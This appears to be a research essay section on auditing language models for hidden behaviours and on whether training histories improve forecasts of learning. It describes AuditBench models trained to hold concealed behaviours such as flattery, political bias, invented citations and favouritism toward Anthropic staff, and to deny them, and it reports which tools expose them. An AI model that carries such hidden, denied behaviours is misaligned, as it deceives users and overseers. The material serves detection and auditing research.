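An inspector who can find a model's dispositions directly may not care about its training history. The broadest test of this is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a set of 56 models built from Llama 3.3 70B. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety.

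The researchers implanted every behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which an AI system had shown it. They then trained all the models not to confess, using either supervised fine-tuning on answers with the confession removed or Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also penalised the original confessing answers and worked better.

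The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess described that behaviour. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best of the 12 tools the researchers added.

With that tool, another AI model writes the openings of many plain texts, and the model under investigation continues them without the usual conversation format. This worked especially well on the models that had learned their behaviour from documents, with success rates of 86.6% after the weaker training against confession and 82.6% after the stronger. Continuing plain text was much like those models' training.

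Another tool makes the model write the user's side of the conversation. One of the hidden behaviours was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and an agent with chat alone rarely found it. When a model with this behaviour wrote the user's messages, the users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent used this recovered fragment of the training data to decide what to ask. It tried different employers and noticed the favouritism, succeeding in 15 of 16 runs on one such model and 14 of 16 on another.

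Much of the difficulty depended on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on models that had learned the same 14 behaviours from demonstrations and had the stronger training. On this second group, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

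In later work by Shenoy and colleagues, the AuditBench agent succeeded in 59% of runs with their self-report adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool in their comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues had reported 58.0% for their best tool, so the real improvement could be very small.

*WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) trained better adapters by blending the weights of pairs of example models and teaching the adapter to describe both behaviours. This relies on the fact that models fine-tuned from the same base are often linearly connected. On smaller AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B, the share of self-reports that named the hidden behaviour rose from about 15% to about 20%. The adapters improved least on models trained on documents and given the stronger training against confession, whereas the agent had struggled most with models trained on demonstrations. How easily a behaviour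 can be identified therefore depends on the detection method as well as on the training.

A failed audit can also have ordinary causes. The agent often didn't use a helpful tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered a basic version of the text-continuation tool, it never used it. In other runs it saw the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. Today's strongest models are far more capable than Haiku 4.5 and might do much better with the same tools. Some behaviours may also be weak, at least in the smaller Qwen versions. Kane and colleagues screened 13 of these models before testing limited-parameter fine-tuning, and only 7 clearly showed the behaviour they were supposed to have.

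### The room left for a record

Since the training method affects how easy a behaviour is to find, knowing the method helps an inspector decide how far to trust a clean result. Suppose 10% of models have a hidden behaviour, an audit finds it as often as the AuditBench agent did, and there are no false alarms. After a clean audit, the chance that a model has a hidden behaviour is 5.1% for the training method that makes it easiest to find and 8.0% for the one that makes it hardest. A record naming only the training method would be enough to tell these cases apart.

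Even with its best tool, the agent failed in 42% of runs, and a training record could help in cases like these. It would probably help a great deal with AuditBench models, because thousands of their training examples openly show or describe the behaviour. Real training data is rarely so explicit, and the researchers who read Ye and colleagues' datasets did little better than chance.

Some evidence suggests that data can fill part of the gap. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) trained a new adapter for each model, using that model's own fine-tuning data. They compared this method with Shenoy and colleagues' adapter, which never sees the data, on seven models with hidden behaviours and one ordinary model. They asked each model every question five times and counted a hit if any answer described the trait they were looking for. The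 hit rate was 66% with the data and 39% without it, and the share of answers that described a false behaviour was 29% with the data and 59% without it. The two methods differ in other ways, so access to the data may not explain the whole improvement.

The new adapters' results depended on what the model had learned, not only on its fine-tuning data. One of the models learned to switch to French whenever a particular marker appeared, and Kutsyk and Zieliński trained an adapter for each of five checkpoints from its fine-tuning. The hit rate was at most 8% for the first two checkpoints, when the model had hardly begun to respond to the marker, and above 50% once it responded reliably. The researchers used the same fine-tuning data to build all five adapters, so the data alone could not have shown which checkpoints had learned to switch.

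## Training records compared directly with the current network

Kutsyk and Zieliński's comparison provides only limited evidence of what access to the fine-tuning data added. Hofmann and Mäder ran a cleaner test on small networks. They gave two forecasters the same measurements of each network, but gave only one of them the training history. Both forecasters had to predict how quickly each network would learn something new, a speed that earlier training can greatly change.

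### How training affects later learning

Networks that train for a long time on changing data often become worse at learning, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers on thousands of tasks in a row. Each task was to tell apart two kinds of object, such as cats and houses. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task they did little better than a linear model, and some did worse, although the tasks had not become harder.

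Language models can lose plasticity too. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models on eight languages in turn, with five billion tokens at a time. After each round of eight, they trained a copy on Vietnamese, which was not in the rotation, and measured how fast its loss fell. Every model eventually got slower at learning Vietnamese. This began after the first round for a model with 5 million weights and after the seventh for one with 83 million. Their fitted formula for the onset, in numbers of tasks, is

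T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269,

where P is the number of weights outside the token table. For a billion weights it gives about 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. That is an extrapolation, but it roughly agrees with an earlier result from Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. The billion-weight model OLMo-1B was better after 3 trillion tokens of pretraining than after 2.3 trillion, yet after instruction tuning the longer-trained version scored over 2% worse on several standard tests.

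Training settings can have a similar effect. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained another billion-weight model with different amounts of weight decay. In the longest runs, a weight decay of 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but 0.3 gave the best reasoning scores after fine-tuning.

A buyer who ranked these models by pretraining loss would have chosen the wrong one to fine-tune. A different measurement of the same weights might have ranked them correctly without the training record, but such a measurement is not easy to find. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge tracked the size of the weights, the share of inactive neurons and the spread of attention, and none of these consistently matched the slowdown.

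Measurements that use the new task itself work better. Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, propose a score they call optimization readiness:

(‖g‖²/L) × ‖g‖²/(‖g‖² + V).

One score predicts how much a checkpoint will improve on a new task from its loss L on that task, its average gradient g, and V, which measures how much the gradient varies from batch to batch. Suppose two checkpoints both have L = 2 and ‖g‖² = 4, but V is 1 for the first and 12 for the second. The first scores 1.6 and the second only 0.5, because a noisy gradient often points the wrong way. On two standard series of tasks, the score correctly predicted which of two checkpoints would improve more over the next ten steps in 98.8% and 90.5% of pairs. The best measure that didn't use the new task's correct answers was right in 76.8% and 86.4%. These were small networks,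 but the result suggests that predictions from training history should be compared with quite good predictions from the current network.

### Forty-two training histories

Hofmann and Mäder used networks with two hidden layers of 128 neurons, which take 32 random numbers as input and predict a single number. Each task has a direction v in input space, and the right answer depends on how far the input extends along v. Tasks are similar when their directions are nearly the same and conflict when their directions are opposite.

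Every network trained on a sequence of 12 tasks, for 100 updates each, and then on a shared "anchor" task for 400 updates. One group repeated the same three tasks in a cycle, another trained on 12 different tasks, and a third alternated between near-copies and near-opposites of the anchor. Each group had 12 networks, and six more served only to check the measurements.

At four points during the anchor task, the researchers ran a probe, in which a copy of the network trained for 100 updates on a new task. They measured Y, the average drop in loss during the probe. The new task resembled the anchor, conflicted with it or was unrelated to any earlier task.

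The baseline forecaster had to predict Y from 748 measurements of the current checkpoint. These included the loss on the new task, the sizes of weights and gradients, the optimizer's momentum, the network's outputs on 64 fixed inputs and the change in loss after a single trial update. The rival forecaster had the same measurements and a summary of the training history, which it updated once per 100 training steps:

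s(t) = A s(t−1) + P e(t).

Here e(t) lists the task's direction and the loss at the beginning and end of that block of training. The researchers fitted A and P to the data. The summary s could have one, two or four numbers. If it has one number and A is 0.5, an event four blocks before the latest one counts a sixteenth as much.

Hofmann and Mäder decided beforehand what would count as success. The training history had to cut the forecasting error by at least 10%, with the lower end of a 90% interval above zero. It also had to cut the error by an average of 5% for a group whose networks the forecaster had never seen.

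### Checking the probe

The researchers altered some networks in a way that should affect learning and checked whether Y changed. They did this because if Y were mostly noise, no history could help predict it, and that failure would not be evidence about histories.

They used the rescaling that complicates mode connectivity, which multiplies a neuron's incoming weights by γ and divides its outgoing weights by γ. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used it to show that one function can sit in an arbitrarily sharp dip of the loss. Take a neuron that outputs awx for positive x. With squared-error loss and a current error of ε, a small step of gradient descent changes the output by

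−ηε(a² + w²)x².

If a and w are both 1, the term in brackets is 2. With γ = 1/8, w becomes 1/8 and a becomes 8, so the term is just over 64. The output is the same, but the next small step moves it 32 times as far. The balance between layers can affect what a network learns later as well as how fast it learns. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simple linear network that the initial relative size of the two layers doesn't affect which solution pretraining reaches, but does affect which one fine-tuning reaches afterwards.

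Hofmann and Mäder's probe failed its first check, which required that rescaling a quarter of the neurons by 1/2 or 2 move Y by at least 0.25 standard deviations more than repeating the measurement did. The largest difference was 0.205 standard deviations. The measurements on conflicting tasks were also not quite reliable enough, so the two researchers followed their rules and recorded the hypothesis as neither supported nor rejected.

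They then planned new checks with stronger rescaling and more repeats. The typical effect rose from 0.208 to 0.684 to 1.447 as γ went from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8. Averaging three repeats brought the reliability for conflicting tasks to 0.940, where 1 means repeated measurements agree perfectly. The researchers already knew the forecasting results when they planned these checks, which is a weakness, but they fixed the plan before collecting new data and did not change the forecasts.

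In the six extra networks, the researchers replaced the 25 least active neurons in each hidden layer with freshly initialised ones every 400 updates. The probe easily detected the replacements immediately afterwards but not 100 or 200 updates later. It found a small effect again after 300 updates, which the researchers cannot explain. A trace of past training can evidently disappear from one measurement but remain in another, since Mutlu could still detect reversed task orders in digit classifiers after 50,000 steps.

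### No gain from the history

Hofmann and Mäder tested the forecasters on six held-out networks. The gain is 1 minus the ratio of the error with the history to the error without it. For the compact summary, the gain is 1 − 1.612/1.328 = −21.4%.

| Forecaster | Error | Gain (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Current checkpoint only | 1.328 | |
| With compact history summary | 1.612 | −21.4% (−91.9 to 8.1) |
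| With larger recurrent network reading the history | 1.644 | −23.8% (−96.6 to 30.0) |
| With fixed, regularized history summary | 1.340 | −0.9% (−2.4 to 1.3) |

Extra information can make a fitted forecaster less accurate, though not an ideal one, because the fit can include coincidental patterns. This seems to have happened here. The recurrent network fitted the 24 training histories better than the baseline did (an error of 0.289 against 0.326), but its error was almost twice the baseline's on six other networks that the researchers used to choose between models (1.185 against 0.642).

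The researchers therefore tried summarizing the history with simple averages and differences, which required no learning, and penalized large coefficients in the forecaster. This summary neither helped nor did much harm. They treat this as a check on the main result and not as an independent test, because the forecaster used the same penalty and checkpoint measurements as the baseline.

The baseline's error was 1.328 standard deviations of Y, measured across the training histories, so it was far from extracting everything relevant from the weights and left plenty of room for improvement. The history could have supplied some of the missing information, but these forecasters did not extract it.

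Part of the reason may be that the histories were so similar. All the networks in a group trained on the same sequence of tasks and differed only in their starting weights and training batches. The 42 histories therefore contained just three sequences, and adding each network's group to the baseline barely changed its error. When the researchers left out a whole group during fitting, the gain from the history ranged from +45.7% for the repetitive group to −245.7% for the diverse one.

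The study also used only six test networks. The researchers calculated that they would need between 195 and 276 to detect a true gain of 10% with 80% probability, and at least 723 to detect a gain of 5%. The upper end of the main interval, 8.1%, is below the required 10%, but it applies to one overfitted way of summarising a history. The positive control showed that the probe could detect a difference between networks, but it did not show that the forecaster could find useful information in a history that contained some.

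### Forecasting the end of a run

In a companion study with many more runs and a more distant target, Hofmann and Mäder trained 1,560 small networks on 13 families of mathematical functions for up to 240 epochs (passes through the data) and tried to forecast each network's final error. They always tested the forecasters on a function family left out of the forecasters' training. The table shows the average error of the forecasts, on a logarithmic scale.

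| Forecast based on | After 12 epochs | After 24 | After 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current validation error, unadjusted | 0.680 | 0.496 | 0.319 |
| Model of the latest measurements | 0.545 | 0.434 | 0.378 |
| Compact history summary | 0.474 | 0.392 | 0.316 |

The history summary outperformed the current validation error by 30.3% after 12 epochs (interval 15.8% to 39.4%) and by 0.8% after 48 epochs (interval −19.8% to 15.2%).

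The 30.3% figure overstates the history's value, because its baseline uses the current error as the forecast and so assumes that the network will stop improving. A model that saw only the latest measurements, but had learned how runs usually continue, was 20% better than that baseline. Forecasts that used the history were 13.1% better than this model's. This advantage disappeared when the forecasting models had trained on runs from all 13 families, so the history may help mainly with unfamiliar kinds of task.

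Adjusting the current value made even more difference in a smaller study of image classifiers. After 6 of 60 epochs, the current accuracy differed from the final accuracy by an average of 28.7 percentage points. A simple formula based on the current accuracy and the type of network predicted the final accuracy with an average error of 6.7 points, compared with 6.8 for the best of ten methods that used the training history.

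Hofmann and Mäder suggest that a training history helps prediction only while the network's current state does not yet carry information about the target. That would explain why the history helped forecast a distant final error early in a run but did not help forecast the next 100 updates. They formed this idea after seeing the results, and the two studies differ in many ways besides how far ahead the target was. They propose testing the idea by varying that distance within a single system.

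Earlier work on forecasting training runs seldom asked whether a run's history predicts its outcome better than a well-adjusted measurement of its current state. The aim was usually to save computing by stopping bad runs early, and crude methods do that well. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch* (2024) reports that elaborate methods improve little on judging each run after a fixed number of epochs, often just one. In *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026) used the first five of 15 epochs to forecast the final accuracy of 23,788 image classifiers, and explained 92% to 99% of its variance. For the combination of network and dataset they describe in most detail, forecasts from a single epoch were almost as good.

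Detailed measurements of a language model's current state can improve forecasts based on its past scores. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) forecast test accuracy from the first 20% of a training run. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, a forecaster that used only past accuracies was off by 0.92 percentage points on average. Adding the current checkpoint's loss on individual tokens reduced the average error to 0.51 points.

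The record of an unfinished training run can include plans for the rest of the run, which the current weights do not determine. The learning rate settings, for example, cover both how the network has trained so far and how it will train next. When Naik and colleagues added four training settings to the early curves, the forecasting error for one kind of network fell from about 7.5 to 4.0 points. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models, some with a code change that would take effect only after the first 20% of the run. Two AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, read descriptions of the runs and correctly predicted which would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs. Picking whichever run was ahead at the time was right in 46%. Inspecting the weights at that point could not have revealed a change that had not happened yet. A finished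 network has no remaining training to predict unless someone trains it further, and that person will know their own plan.

Zhao and colleagues also found that showing GPT-5.6 Sol the complete curves of three similar runs cut its error on loss curves by 39%. A record is useful here partly because it shows which finished runs are similar, much as a registry of models with known faults would help a buyer judge a new model.

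### From ease of learning to goals

Hofmann and Mäder make no claims about large models or language. Their networks predict one number and have nothing resembling a goal, and Y measures how fast a network learns rather than what it tends to do. Learning speed can matter to someone planning to fine-tune a model, but measuring it would not have exposed the behavioral couplings in the Ducky experiment, since both copies might have learned the rubber-duck style equally fast.

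Their baseline also used information about the new task that an inspector looking for hidden goals usually lacks. It included the loss on that task and one trial update, so it already contained a small sample of what it had to forecast. The equivalent for a goal would be limited-parameter fine-tuning, which an inspector can try only after deciding which goal to suspect. A forecaster with a training record might therefore do better against an ordinary audit than against these 748 measurements.

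The training histories differ just as much. Four numbers may be enough to summarize 12 tasks that each consist of a direction, but four numbers summarizing a thousand documents would leave out whatever in them links a duck to hostility. Someone reading the documents would look for that kind of detail.

The comparison would work for goals with few changes. Both inspectors should have the same tests and time, but only one should have the training record. The models should come from many different training histories, with some kinds of training held out for the final test. Planted dispositions could serve as a positive control for the tests, and a few records with an obvious clue could show whether the inspectors use what they read. The main obstacle may be the number of models. If goals were as hard to forecast as Y, detecting a 10% gain would take about 200 models for the final test alone,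 and AuditBench has 56.
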